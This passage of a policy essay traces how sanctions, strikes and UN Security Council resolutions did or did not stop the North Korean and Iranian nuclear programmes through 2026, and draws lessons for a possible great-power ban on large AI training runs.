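Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 governments want nuclear weapons and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 14 of those 15, so six programmes begin, and actual sanctions then stop one. Someone who counts only the programmes that began sees one success in six, although the policy has prevented or ended 15 programmes out of 20. This is a selection effect, because sanctions are imposed on the governments that had already decided they could live with them.

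Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested whether the threat of American sanctions had deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. He compared countries around the world between 1950 and 2000, compiled the cases in which the United States had imposed sanctions over nuclear weapons, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. In the late 1970s Congress made American threats more believable by passing laws that required the government to cut off aid to states that took certain steps towards a bomb. Miller found that countries that relied on American trade, aid or troops became less likely to start a programme after that date, as would be expected if the threat worked.

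Sanctions can also stop a programme already under way if its leaders underestimated the risk of being sanctioned. South Korea and Taiwan began theirs before Congress acted, then faced penalties they had not expected. Jacob (2023) studied Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran and found that sanctions sometimes helped end weapons work by limiting a state's resources or weakening its reasons for continuing.

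The main difficulty with Miller's argument is that a deterred government looks much like one that never wanted a bomb. It has no programme to find, and its leaders have little reason to record that they gave in to foreign pressure. Julia Macdonald, reviewing the book, observes that Miller mostly infers the target governments' thinking from their actions. Miller agrees that more of their own documents would have helped.

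The timing is suggestive, though. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, with the Nonproliferation Treaty already in force. Since the late 1970s, Miller says, no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one. American protection alone does not easily explain the change, because South Korea and Taiwan already had it before then, though both had begun to doubt it.

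In the same decade, more countries also joined the treaty and the suppliers began to coordinate. Miller replies that export controls would have hindered everyone, not only America's friends. The historian Jayita Sarkar instead doubts that America had a consistent policy at all, because she finds so many exceptions, including India's fuel and the tolerance of Pakistan's programme. Those exceptions gave other governments some reason to hope for leniency, but they don't show that Taiwan could count on it. Miller's theory requires only that enough dependent governments took the threat seriously. The threat probably did deter some of them, but nobody can say how many.

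Suppliers can create dependence by exporting technology. Nye said in a 1987 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that the United States had exported civilian nuclear technology partly to gain leverage over the buyers. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that countries with nuclear power have been no more likely than others to seek a bomb, partly because they have more to lose from sanctions. A supplier loses some of this leverage when it cuts a country off, and by 1998 India had little nuclear trade left to lose.

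### What the strike on Osirak did

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The raid's legality and success are still disputed. Israel's supporters point out that Iraq never got a nuclear weapon.

*Revisiting Osirak*, by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, concludes from new Iraqi sources that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. In her 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that the Iraqis wanted experience that would be useful if they later acquired a better reactor without inspectors, and had not meant to make bomb material in Osirak itself. After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed Iraq to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

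The raid also made the work harder, because without the reactor Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, a slower route. Iraq ran the programme very inefficiently. Even so, Braut-Hegghammer judges that it was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991.

Her evidence on what Iraq did after the raid is good, but it cannot settle what Iraq would have done without one. Saddam was already at war with Iran and might have expanded the programme later in the decade anyway. According to Arms Control Wonk (2005), Iraqi scientists published many of their recollections after the American invasion of 2003. People in their position might well have played down their earlier intentions. But the speed of the change after the raid makes it hard to believe the two were unconnected.

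Braut-Hegghammer counts only three limited strikes of this kind up to 2011: the Allied sabotage of a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942 and 1943, Osirak, and Israel's bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. She suggests that a strike is most likely to discourage a state with very little nuclear industry, which may find rebuilding too expensive. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, but the civil war that began soon afterwards may also explain that. A state that can already make its own bomb material may hurry to finish a weapon. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and three cases are too few to establish more than that.

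Attackers also choose their targets selectively. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe model a government that monitors a rival's nuclear programme but cannot see it clearly. They find that the government will wait to attack until a bomb seems imminent. The strikes that Braut-Hegghammer lists hit programmes at an earlier stage. Both accounts can be right if the attackers overestimated how close their rivals were to a bomb, as Israel seems to have done with Osirak.

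### When exclusion worked

Exclusion stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States for nuclear supplies and defence and could not turn to the Soviet Union instead. India was harder to coerce because it was large and relatively self-sufficient, had no American alliance to lose, and could buy Soviet weapons for much of the period.

Where exclusion only caused delay, the length of the delay depended largely on what the excluded country could still buy. India used ordinary chips to build a substitute for the supercomputer it was denied in about three years, but needed two decades for a rocket engine that it had to learn to make from scratch. An AI ban that covered only the largest data centres would be closer to the supercomputer case, unless the two powers also controlled smaller quantities of chips. Timing also mattered, because the Soviet Union stopped helping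 China, and Canada stopped helping India, only after teaching them much of what they needed.

Exclusion was most likely to backfire when the excluded state already faced an armed enemy and had no offer of protection it could trust, as happened with Pakistan and, more slowly, with India. Israel's raid on Iraq destroyed one reactor, but it gave Iraq another reason to want a bomb and left nobody in place to see what the Iraqis did next. Defeat in a later war finally ended the Iraqi programme, after which inspectors spent years in the country finding and destroying the equipment while sanctions continued.

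## 2006–2017: the Security Council acts together against North Korea and Iran

Between 2006 and 2017 the United Nations Security Council adopted nine major resolutions on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes and seven on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States, China and Russia voted for all sixteen. They used the Council to order a weaker state to stop developing a technology and to order all other states to help, much as great powers might use it to impose a joint ban on AI projects.

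Both countries had joined the NPT, which gave the Council a stronger case than it would have against a state that had signed no such treaty. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iran stayed in, but it had hidden its main enrichment plant from inspectors until an opposition group exposed the site in 2002. It said the treaty entitled it to enrich uranium for peaceful use.

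### Nine unanimous votes on North Korea

All fifteen Council members voted for each of the nine resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association. Every one followed a nuclear test or a rocket launch:

| Resolution | Date | Came after | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | First nuclear test | Ban on supplying heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
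| 1874 | June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Wider arms embargo; authority to inspect suspicious cargo; panel of experts |
| 2087 | January 2013 | Satellite launch | More names on the blacklist |
| 2094 | March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| 2270 | March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test, satellite launch | Inspection of all cargo; ban on coal and iron exports, with a large exemption |
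| 2321 | November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Annual cap on coal exports; ban on exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| 2371 | August 2017 | Two long-range missile tests | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 | September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; refined oil capped at 2 million barrels a year |
| 2397 | December 2017 | Long-range missile test | Refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels a year and crude at 4 million; return of workers abroad |

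China and Russia usually got something in return for their votes. The Council responded to North Korea's first nuclear test within five days, but the meeting record, *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (United Nations, 2006), shows that members immediately qualified their support. China's ambassador did not approve of inspecting North Korean cargo, and the resolution only called on states to cooperate in inspections under their own laws. Russia's ambassador wanted strict Council control over the measures and criticised governments that added their own sanctions. Argentina voted in favour but announced that it did not intend to legislate on goods with both civilian and military uses.

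Until 2012 the sanctions mainly targeted North Korea's elite and its weapons programmes, as Open Nuclear Network's *UN Security Council Sanctions on the DPRK* describes. In 2016 and 2017 the Council extended them to most of the country's trade, and the bargaining turned to exemptions. Resolution 2270 banned coal exports except where the trade served people's "livelihoods". This exemption was wide enough to permit business as usual, according to NK News' *UNSC N.Korea sanctions in plain English*. The Council also exempted Russian coal shipped through the North Korean port of Rajin. When it banned joint ventures with North Korea in 2017, it made exceptions for the Rajin project and for hydroelectric plants that China and North Korea shared.

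The hardest bargaining was over oil. In September 2017 the United States circulated a draft with a full oil embargo and an asset freeze on North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. China and Russia objected, and the final text dropped both measures, instead capping supplies of refined products and freezing crude oil at the previous year's level. In December the Council cut the cap on refined products by a further 75 per cent but again left crude at about its existing level, according to the American Society of International Law. A late change also gave governments 24 months instead of 12 to send North Korean workers home, according to Reuters' *South Korea weighs support for tougher sanctions on North* (2017). Most of those workers were in China and Russia.

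China had accepted only limited sanctions after the nuclear tests of 2006, 2009 and 2013, so the tests alone do not explain why it accepted much tougher ones from 2016. One difference was American pressure on foreign companies. Two weeks before resolution 2270, President Obama signed a law that widened the American government's powers to penalise firms doing business with North Korea. Eight days before resolution 2375, President Trump threatened to stop all trade with any country that dealt with North Korea. But by then North Korea had also tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland, and Trump was talking openly of war. China may have agreed to sanctions partly to avert an attack on its neighbour.

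### What trade data and the UN's experts found

Resolution 2321 limited North Korea's coal exports to 7.5 million tonnes or about $401 million a year, whichever came first. Chinese customs recorded imports of about 22.5 million tonnes in 2016, so the cap would cut the trade by two-thirds. The resolution allowed about 1 million tonnes for December 2016, and China imported roughly twice that, but in February 2017 it announced that it would suspend its purchases for the rest of the year.

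China's total recorded imports from North Korea fell by about a third in 2017 and by nearly nine-tenths in 2018, when the later bans were in full effect. These are Chinese government figures that leave out smuggling, and China had stopped publishing data on its crude oil deliveries to North Korea. Even so, a fall that large is hard to explain unless China enforced much of what it had voted for.

In 2009 the Council set up the UN Panel of Experts to monitor the sanctions. In March 2018 the panel reported that North Korea had been evading them and had earned nearly $200 million from banned exports between January and September 2017. Ships had carried coal to China, Russia, Malaysia, South Korea and Vietnam, often with false papers about its origin, and tankers had transferred oil at sea. For comparison, China alone had paid more than $1 billion for North Korean coal in 2016.

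Most of the monitoring depended on governments' reports about themselves. In 2006 the Council gave every UN member a month to report how it was carrying out the sanctions, and ten years later almost half had not replied, according to NK News. Under resolution 2397, a state that sold refined oil to North Korea had to notify a UN committee of the amounts every thirty days. China and Russia were the main sellers, so the committee could track sales against the cap only if they reported honestly. Under an AI ban, the United States and China would similarly report on chip sales by their own companies.

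### How the Council agreed on Iran

The votes on Iran were less uniform, as UN records and the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* show:

| Resolution | Date | For–against–abstaining | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | July 2006 | 14–1–0 (Qatar against) | Demand to suspend enrichment; no sanctions |
| 1737 | December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Ban on nuclear and missile supplies; asset freezes |
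| 1747 | March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports |
| 1803 | March 2008 | 14–0–1 (Indonesia abstaining) | Travel bans; call to inspect suspicious cargo |
| 1835 | September 2008 | 15–0–0 | Earlier demands restated |
| 1929 | June 2010 | 12–2–1 (Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstaining) | Embargo on most heavy weapons; ban on work on nuclear-capable missiles |
| 2231 | July 2015 | 15–0–0 | Endorsement of the nuclear deal; procedure for lifting sanctions |

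The first resolution gave Iran a month to suspend enrichment. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had wanted sanctions to follow automatically if Iran refused, according to RFE/RL, but Russia and China secured a text that required a further decision. The second resolution exempted equipment and fuel for light-water reactors, which protected Russia's contract to build the power station at Bushehr. By 2008 the permanent members and Germany were combining modest new sanctions with a promise of more diplomacy, in what the Arms Control Association calls a "package deal".

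Resolution 1929 was the toughest of the series, but it did not restrict Iran's oil and gas trade, in which China had large interests. Less than three weeks before the vote, the United States lifted sanctions on several Russian organisations, including the state arms exporter, and the timing suggests that this was partly in exchange for Russia's support. Peter Crail (2010), an analyst at the Arms Control Association, noted that the resolution's binding rules mostly covered named people and companies, and that it only called on states to take many of its wider financial and shipping measures.

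American officials said openly that they wanted a UN resolution partly as a legal basis for allies' own sanctions. The Obama administration had also asked Congress to delay a bill against Iran's energy sector until the UN talks ended, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Security Council approves new, 'binding' Iran sanctions*. Congress passed the bill within weeks of the Security Council vote. The European Union banned Iranian oil in 2012, and foreign banks that handled payments for it risked penalties under American law. Iran's crude exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013. China and Russia had voted for the UN resolution, but the United States and its allies applied most of the economic pressure.

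### Brazil and Turkey offer another way

Three weeks before the vote on resolution 1929, Brazil and Turkey, both elected members of the Council, had negotiated their own agreement with Iran. Under the Tehran Declaration of 17 May 2010 (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs*, 2010), Iran would deposit 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in Turkey within a month of the other side's acceptance. Within a year, it would receive 120 kilograms of fuel for a Tehran research reactor that made medical isotopes. Iran would still own the uranium, and Turkey would return it on request if the other side broke the agreement.

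The United States, France and Russia had proposed almost the same exchange in October 2009. In April 2010, Obama had written to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, urging him to press Iran to leave its uranium in Turkey. Yet the day after the declaration, the permanent members sent their draft sanctions to the rest of the Council.

Their main objection was that Iran's programme had advanced since October. Crail (2010), in *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran*, reports a French estimate that the stockpile had grown from about 1,600 kilograms in October to between 2,000 and 2,400. The exchange would have removed 1,200 kilograms, about enough for one bomb if further enriched. That would have left Iran with some 400 kilograms in October, but 800 to 1,200 in May. Iran had also begun enriching uranium to 20 per cent in February, which would shorten the route to weapons-grade material,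 and it said it would continue.

Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, protested that nobody had told him the 20 per cent enrichment would ruin the deal. American officials replied that they had raised it with Brazil, and that Obama's letter was never meant to set out their full position. They also suspected that Iran had signed only to escape sanctions. Even if they were right, Iran could still have handed over its uranium, and the great powers could have tested the offer by accepting it.

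Brazil and Turkey complained about both the content of the decision and how it was made. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010), the Brazilian ambassador objected that the five permanent members and one non-member, Germany, had negotiated behind closed doors for a month. The formal reply to the declaration arrived only hours before the vote. Turkey's ambassador said the reply's timing and negative tone had determined his country's position, though he agreed that Iran had serious questions to answer.

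China and Russia had both welcomed the declaration, but they voted for the sanctions anyway. The five permanent members had spent months agreeing on the text and had little reason to reopen it when a third party found a different solution. Brazil and Turkey could not stop the resolution, which needed only nine votes. Lula still signed a decree in August to carry it out. Turkey said it would respect the UN sanctions but not the additional American and European ones, and for a time it paid for Iranian gas in a way that let Iran buy gold.

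### The deal of 2015

Iran kept building centrifuges as the sanctions tightened, and had installed about 19,000 by late 2013. By then the United States had indicated that it might accept some enrichment, although all the Council's earlier resolutions had ordered Iran to suspend it. Iranians had also elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who promised to negotiate. The two sides reached an interim agreement that November and the full deal on 14 July 2015.

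Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich to at most 3.67 per cent and keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, a quarter of the amount in the Tehran Declaration. It would rebuild a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, and admit inspectors to more places. In return, the other parties would lift or suspend their nuclear sanctions. Iran's stockpile had grown since 2010, and in December 2015 it sent more than 11,000 kilograms of enriched uranium to Russia. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had met its initial obligations.

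Resolution 2231 also contained an unusual solution to a problem Bernard Baruch had raised in 1946, that a permanent member could use its veto to protect a state that broke the rules. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so for ten years a single Western veto could restore sanctions on Iran, and neither China nor Russia could prevent it. An AI agreement could include a similar clause, but China and Russia accepted this one for a limited time and as part of a deal that Iran had also accepted.

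### Why the two programmes ended differently

On 3 September 2017, while Iran was still observing its limits, North Korea tested what it called a hydrogen bomb. Most estimates put the explosion at well over 100 kilotons, several times larger than any earlier North Korean test and consistent with a thermonuclear weapon.

Iran was more exposed to economic pressure than North Korea because it sold oil to many countries and needed foreign banks to collect the money. About nine-tenths of North Korea's trade was with China, so sanctions could do little until China agreed to them. Iran also faced its heaviest sanctions when it had no bomb, whereas North Korea faced severe restrictions only after its fourth nuclear test. The North Korean case is therefore weak evidence about whether the same sanctions would have worked in 2006.

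China's fear of a North Korean collapse helps to explain the delay. A collapse could have sent refugees across the two countries' border, which is about 1,400 kilometres long, and eventually brought American troops closer to it. Iran's troubles posed no comparable danger to China. Consistent with this fear, China agreed to ban most of North Korea's exports but preserved its supply of crude oil, the fuel the country could least do without. The fear explains why the pressure was weak better than it explains why North Korea was so determined to have the bomb.

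The terms also differed, in that the deal let Iran keep a limited programme while the Council demanded that North Korea abandon its own completely. But North Korea had received less demanding offers. In February 2012 it agreed to suspend nuclear and long-range missile tests, and enrichment at its main nuclear site, in exchange for American food aid. The agreement collapsed after North Korea tried to launch a satellite that April, even though the rocket broke up soon after lift-off.

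How far each programme had advanced probably mattered most. American intelligence judged that Iran had stopped organised work on a weapon in 2003, so its leaders could accept limits without giving up anything they already relied on for defence. North Korea had tested a bomb before the Council imposed its first sanctions, and its officials later pointed to Libya, whose ruler gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and was overthrown in a NATO-backed rebellion in 2011. Two cases are too few to separate these causes with much confidence. The delay is still a serious warning for an AI ban, because nearly eleven years passed between North Korea's first test and the full ban on its coal exports, while a large training run takes a few months.

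## 2018–2026: the Council divides over North Korea and Iran

The Security Council has not tightened its sanctions on North Korea since December 2017. In 2018 North Korea suspended its nuclear and long-range missile tests, and Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Singapore. China and Russia thought the Council should ease the sanctions in response, while the United States wanted to keep them until North Korea had disarmed.

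Over the next eight years all three governments stopped upholding parts of the policy they had voted for together. China and Russia let banned trade continue and later used their vetoes. The United States abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran while Iran was complying with it.

### Coal barges and oil tankers

North Korea kept exporting coal despite the 2017 ban. The Council's Panel of Experts estimated that the country shipped about 3.7 million tonnes, worth some $370 million, in the first eight months of 2019, mostly by transferring it to Chinese barges at sea. At that rate, a year's exports would have been about a quarter of what China alone imported from North Korea in 2016, so the ban still stopped much of the trade.

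In 2018 and again in 2019, the United States told the Council's sanctions committee that smuggled deliveries had taken North Korea over its annual cap on refined oil, and asked for a halt to further sales. China and Russia asked for more evidence, and because the committee decides by consensus, it did not order the halt. In December 2019, China and Russia circulated a draft resolution that would have lifted the bans on seafood and textile exports and let North Korean workers stay abroad, but they never put it to a vote.

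It is hard to tell how much of this was deliberate. A barge owner can buy cheap coal without the government's approval, though China could probably have policed its own coast better. Trade figures from after January 2020 are little help, because North Korea closed its border that month to keep out Covid-19 and its trade with China collapsed for reasons unrelated to sanctions.

### The vetoes of 2022 and 2024

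North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in March 2022. In Resolution 2397, adopted in 2017 with Chinese and Russian votes, the Council had promised to restrict oil supplies further if this happened. The United States therefore proposed lowering the annual caps by a quarter, to 3 million barrels of crude oil and 375,000 of refined products. On 26 May thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft, the first veto of sanctions on North Korea since they began in 2006. They could do this because carrying out the promise required a new resolution.

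Russia went further in March 2024 by vetoing the annual renewal of the Panel of Experts. Thirteen members voted to keep it, and China abstained. The veto came weeks after the panel said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between Russia and North Korea (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*).

Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused the West of trying to strangle North Korea with sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. But the text Russia vetoed already included a concession, linking the panel's renewal to a broader discussion of sanctions (Malta's mission to the United Nations, *Security Council adoption of the mandate renewal of the 1718 Committee* (2024)). The United States and four allies said Russia wanted to silence investigations into its own violations (Japan's mission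 to the United Nations, *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (2024)). The panel closed on 30 April 2024, although the sanctions it had monitored remained legally binding.

That October, eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the panel. The team publishes reports, but it has no UN mandate. China and Russia do not take part, so they can dismiss its findings as their opponents' accusations, which was harder when the panel included Chinese and Russian experts.

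### Russia becomes North Korea's customer

The new team's first report, in May 2025, estimated that North Korea had sent Russia as many as 9 million artillery shells and rockets in 2024, and at least 100 ballistic missiles by then. In return, Russia had supplied more than a million barrels of refined oil in eight months, over twice the annual limit. These estimates come from governments that oppose both countries, but the two have been fairly open about their alliance. In June 2024 Putin and Kim signed a treaty promising each other military help if attacked, and later that year North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region.

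North Korea had large stocks of ammunition that fitted Russia's Soviet-designed guns. It was also willing to sell, because the Council's 2009 ban on all its arms exports had left it with few other customers. Russia was already under heavy Western sanctions for invading Ukraine, so it had less to lose by breaking the ban.

The invented numbers from the Cold War example illustrate how this changes an enforcer's decision. In that example, each superpower gave up 4 points to avoid losing 5 to another state's bomb. Suppose enforcement now also makes Moscow give up ammunition worth 3. Moscow would lose 7 by enforcing and 5 by not enforcing, so it would refuse. To change Moscow's mind, Washington would have to give it at least 2 points. With its own 4, Washington would then be giving up 6 to avoid losing 5, so no deal would benefit both.

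By September 2024, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was describing North Korea's denuclearisation as a closed issue.

### The United States leaves the Iran deal

On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran and restored American sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Trump objected to the deal itself, because some of the limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

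Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed them in 2019. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. At the Security Council in September 2025, France blamed Iran's decision to stop complying, while China said the withdrawal had left Iran no choice, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Iran did have choices, including staying within the limits and working with the Europeans, but it had lost much of the economic benefit for which it had accepted the limits.

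Smuggling weakens the pressure on a state that breaks the rules. When one side quits a deal that the other is keeping, the next government offered a deal has a reason to refuse, since it cannot be sure the benefits will last beyond an American election. The foreign minister with the training run would have to consider this if Washington offered her chips or security guarantees for stopping it.

By withdrawing, the United States also lost its influence over the deal's enforcement. In August 2020 it asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. It then tried to restore all the old UN sanctions through the deal's veto-proof "snapback" clause. Thirteen of the other fourteen members, including Britain and France, replied that a state that had left the deal could not use the clause.

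### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and killed several of its nuclear scientists. American forces then struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting lasted twelve days. Iran restricted inspections afterwards, and by September France was complaining that nobody outside Iran knew the location of about 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

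Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback clause on 28 August 2025. They had offered to delay it if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed their concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed with only four votes in favour. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records that a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later. The UN Secretariat holds that the sanctions returned on 27 September.

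Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia and China argue that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and so could not use its snapback clause, and that the matter ended when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The first argument resembles the one the Europeans made to the Americans in 2020, but it is weaker here because the Europeans never left the deal, though in 2023 they kept some sanctions that it required them to lift. The resolution only required a party to notify the Council of a serious breach, which the Europeans did.

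So the clause worked as its drafters intended. But the sanctions also need monitors, whose work Russia and China could still obstruct. The two countries rejected all eight candidates the UN Secretariat proposed for a new expert panel on Iran in April 2026, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Because of the dispute, Council members could not agree on committee chairs, and by September the Iran committee still had no chair and could not work. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed the panel's mandate.

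The main votes since 2018 show how far the Council had moved from its earlier agreement:

| Date | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Extend arms embargo on Iran | 2–2–11 | Too few votes |
| May 2022 | Tighten sanctions on North Korea | 13–2–0 | China and Russia vetoed |
| March 2024 | Renew North Korea panel | 13–1–1 | Russia vetoed |
| 19 September 2025 | Keep sanctions on Iran lifted | 4–9–2 | Too few votes; snapback proceeded |
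| 26 September 2025 | Extend resolution 2231 by six months | 4–9–2 | Too few votes |
| September 2026 | Renew Iran panel | 11–2–2 | China and Russia vetoed |

A week before the last of these votes, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had asked its director to report Iran's breach of its inspection obligations to the Council. The board had last made such a referral in 2006, and the Council unanimously imposed sanctions less than a year later.

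An AI agreement with a snapback clause would have the same weakness unless it also protected the inspectors' appointment, mandate and budget from a veto. Even then, a large country could refuse to enforce the sanctions. The veto did not repeal the measures against Iran, as the British ambassador correctly said, but Chinese and Russian companies have little to fear from UN rules that their own governments say do not exist.

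### War over Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. China's representative complained that they attacked before the latest nuclear talks had ended, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. In May, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly accused the attackers of violating international law (Gulf Today, 2026).

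Iran responded by restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June. The proposed terms included reopening the strait and lifting the blockade (Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Peace Deal Looms, New Military Action Flares Near Hormuz Strait* (2026)). But the agreement soon failed because of a dispute over the strait, and further talks in September did not end the deadlock, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

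On 4 December Iran was still insisting on seven conditions for reopening the strait. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that the American blockade had by then turned back or redirected 163 vessels, and that oil prices were more than 30 per cent above prewar levels. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

The attacks seriously damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has not tested a bomb. But they have not revealed where Iran's uranium is. In March 2026 France said that Iran had 450 kilograms, enough for several weapons, and that its location remained secret. The United States could bomb Iran without Chinese or Russian consent, but getting inspectors back into every site would require Iran's agreement or an occupation.

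### Agreement on Iran, silence on North Korea

On 24 September 2026, a week after China vetoed the Iran panel, Trump and Xi met in Washington. The White House said they had agreed that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon and that no country could charge tolls on international waterways (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a softer shared position, that Iran should honour its stated commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

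Iran could accept the softer version without changing anything, since it has always denied wanting a bomb. China shares the American interest in open shipping because it buys much of its oil from the Gulf. But the reported terms included no joint sanctions or inspections, and China had just helped keep the UN's monitors from working.

The United States and China said less about North Korea. During Trump's visit to Beijing in 2017, they had said that they would not accept it as a nuclear-weapon state, according to the White House. *China's use of 'denuclearization' in summit statement significant despite dilution* (Ji, 2024) quotes a South Korean official as saying that China had generally avoided the word "denuclearisation" since 2023, though its underlying position had not changed. China's military white paper of November 2025 left out the denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula, and about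 a week later the American National Security Strategy did not mention North Korea.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea’s denuclearization drops simultaneously from U.S., Chinese security documents* (2025) cautioned that the omissions did not prove either government had accepted a nuclear North Korea. Some analysts thought Washington was trying to draw Kim back into talks. In September 2026 the White House said only that Trump and Xi had discussed North Korea.

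Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November for the first summit of the three leaders. In their "Declaration toward Peace", they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they set no timetable and did not mention the war with Iran, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration did not mention the Korean Peninsula either, though Chinese state television said the leaders had discussed it (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to hold dialogue on nuclear risks*). Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply.

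This was more than the three had managed at the Nonproliferation Treaty's 2022 review conference, which ended without agreement mainly because Russia blocked it. But a promise to talk about proliferation is far from a plan to stop any particular country. The leaders also called the principle of state consent fundamentally important, in a passage that also warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its authority (News' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026)). The wording is probably a response to the court's arrest warrant for Putin. If the three tried to impose a joint ban, any of the excluded states could cite the same principle against them.

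### Was it rivalry, or what the sanctioned states could offer?

The Quincy Institute attributes the breakdown partly to growing rivalry among the three powers and partly to Russia's need for North Korean and Iranian weapons. These explanations overlap, because Russia needed the weapons for a war in which the United States was arming the other side. But if rivalry was the main cause, cooperation should have declined on most issues as relations worsened. If the sanctioned states' usefulness mattered more, each enforcer should instead have changed its policy when a particular state had something it wanted.

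Russia's relations with the Western powers were already poor when the Council cooperated most. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, yet it helped to conclude the Iran deal in 2015 and voted for every round of sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017. Even after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it agreed to renew the North Korea panel that March and again in March 2023. It vetoed the panel's renewal only in 2024, when it was buying North Korean arms and the panel was investigating them. North Korea's usefulness to Russia therefore explains the veto fairly well.

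North Korea's arms shipments to Russia do not explain the veto of May 2022, which came more than a year before the large shipments began. China joined that veto but abstained in 2024, when Russia had much more to hide than China did. The worsening great-power rivalry probably mattered more in 2022, along with a disagreement about North Korea that went back to 2018. China and Russia thought the United States should offer sanctions relief, and they may have believed that tighter sanctions would achieve nothing.

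China's position on Iran is harder to explain. The Quincy Institute notes that China now imports more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020. But the sanctions China voted for in 2010 had spared the oil trade, so it could have recognised their return in 2025 and kept buying. When its ambassador, Fu Cong, vetoed the panel, he called American attacks the root of the crisis, according to Mehr News Agency's *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*. Blaming the United States was convenient for China, but China had also spent years supporting a deal that Washington then abandoned, so it had some reason to doubt that new pressure would lead to a lasting agreement.

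The end of the war in Ukraine would be a better test. Russia will then need fewer shells, so if it supports North Korea mainly to get them, it should become more willing to restore some monitoring. If it does not, the wider rivalry or the new alliance probably matters more.

North Korea mainly supplied Russia with ammunition, which had little to do with the nuclear programme the sanctions were meant to stop. A state under an AI ban might instead have engineers, spare electricity or chip factories to offer, which the United States or China would want most when it feared falling behind the other in AI.

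## 2023–2025: proposals to apply the nuclear model to AI

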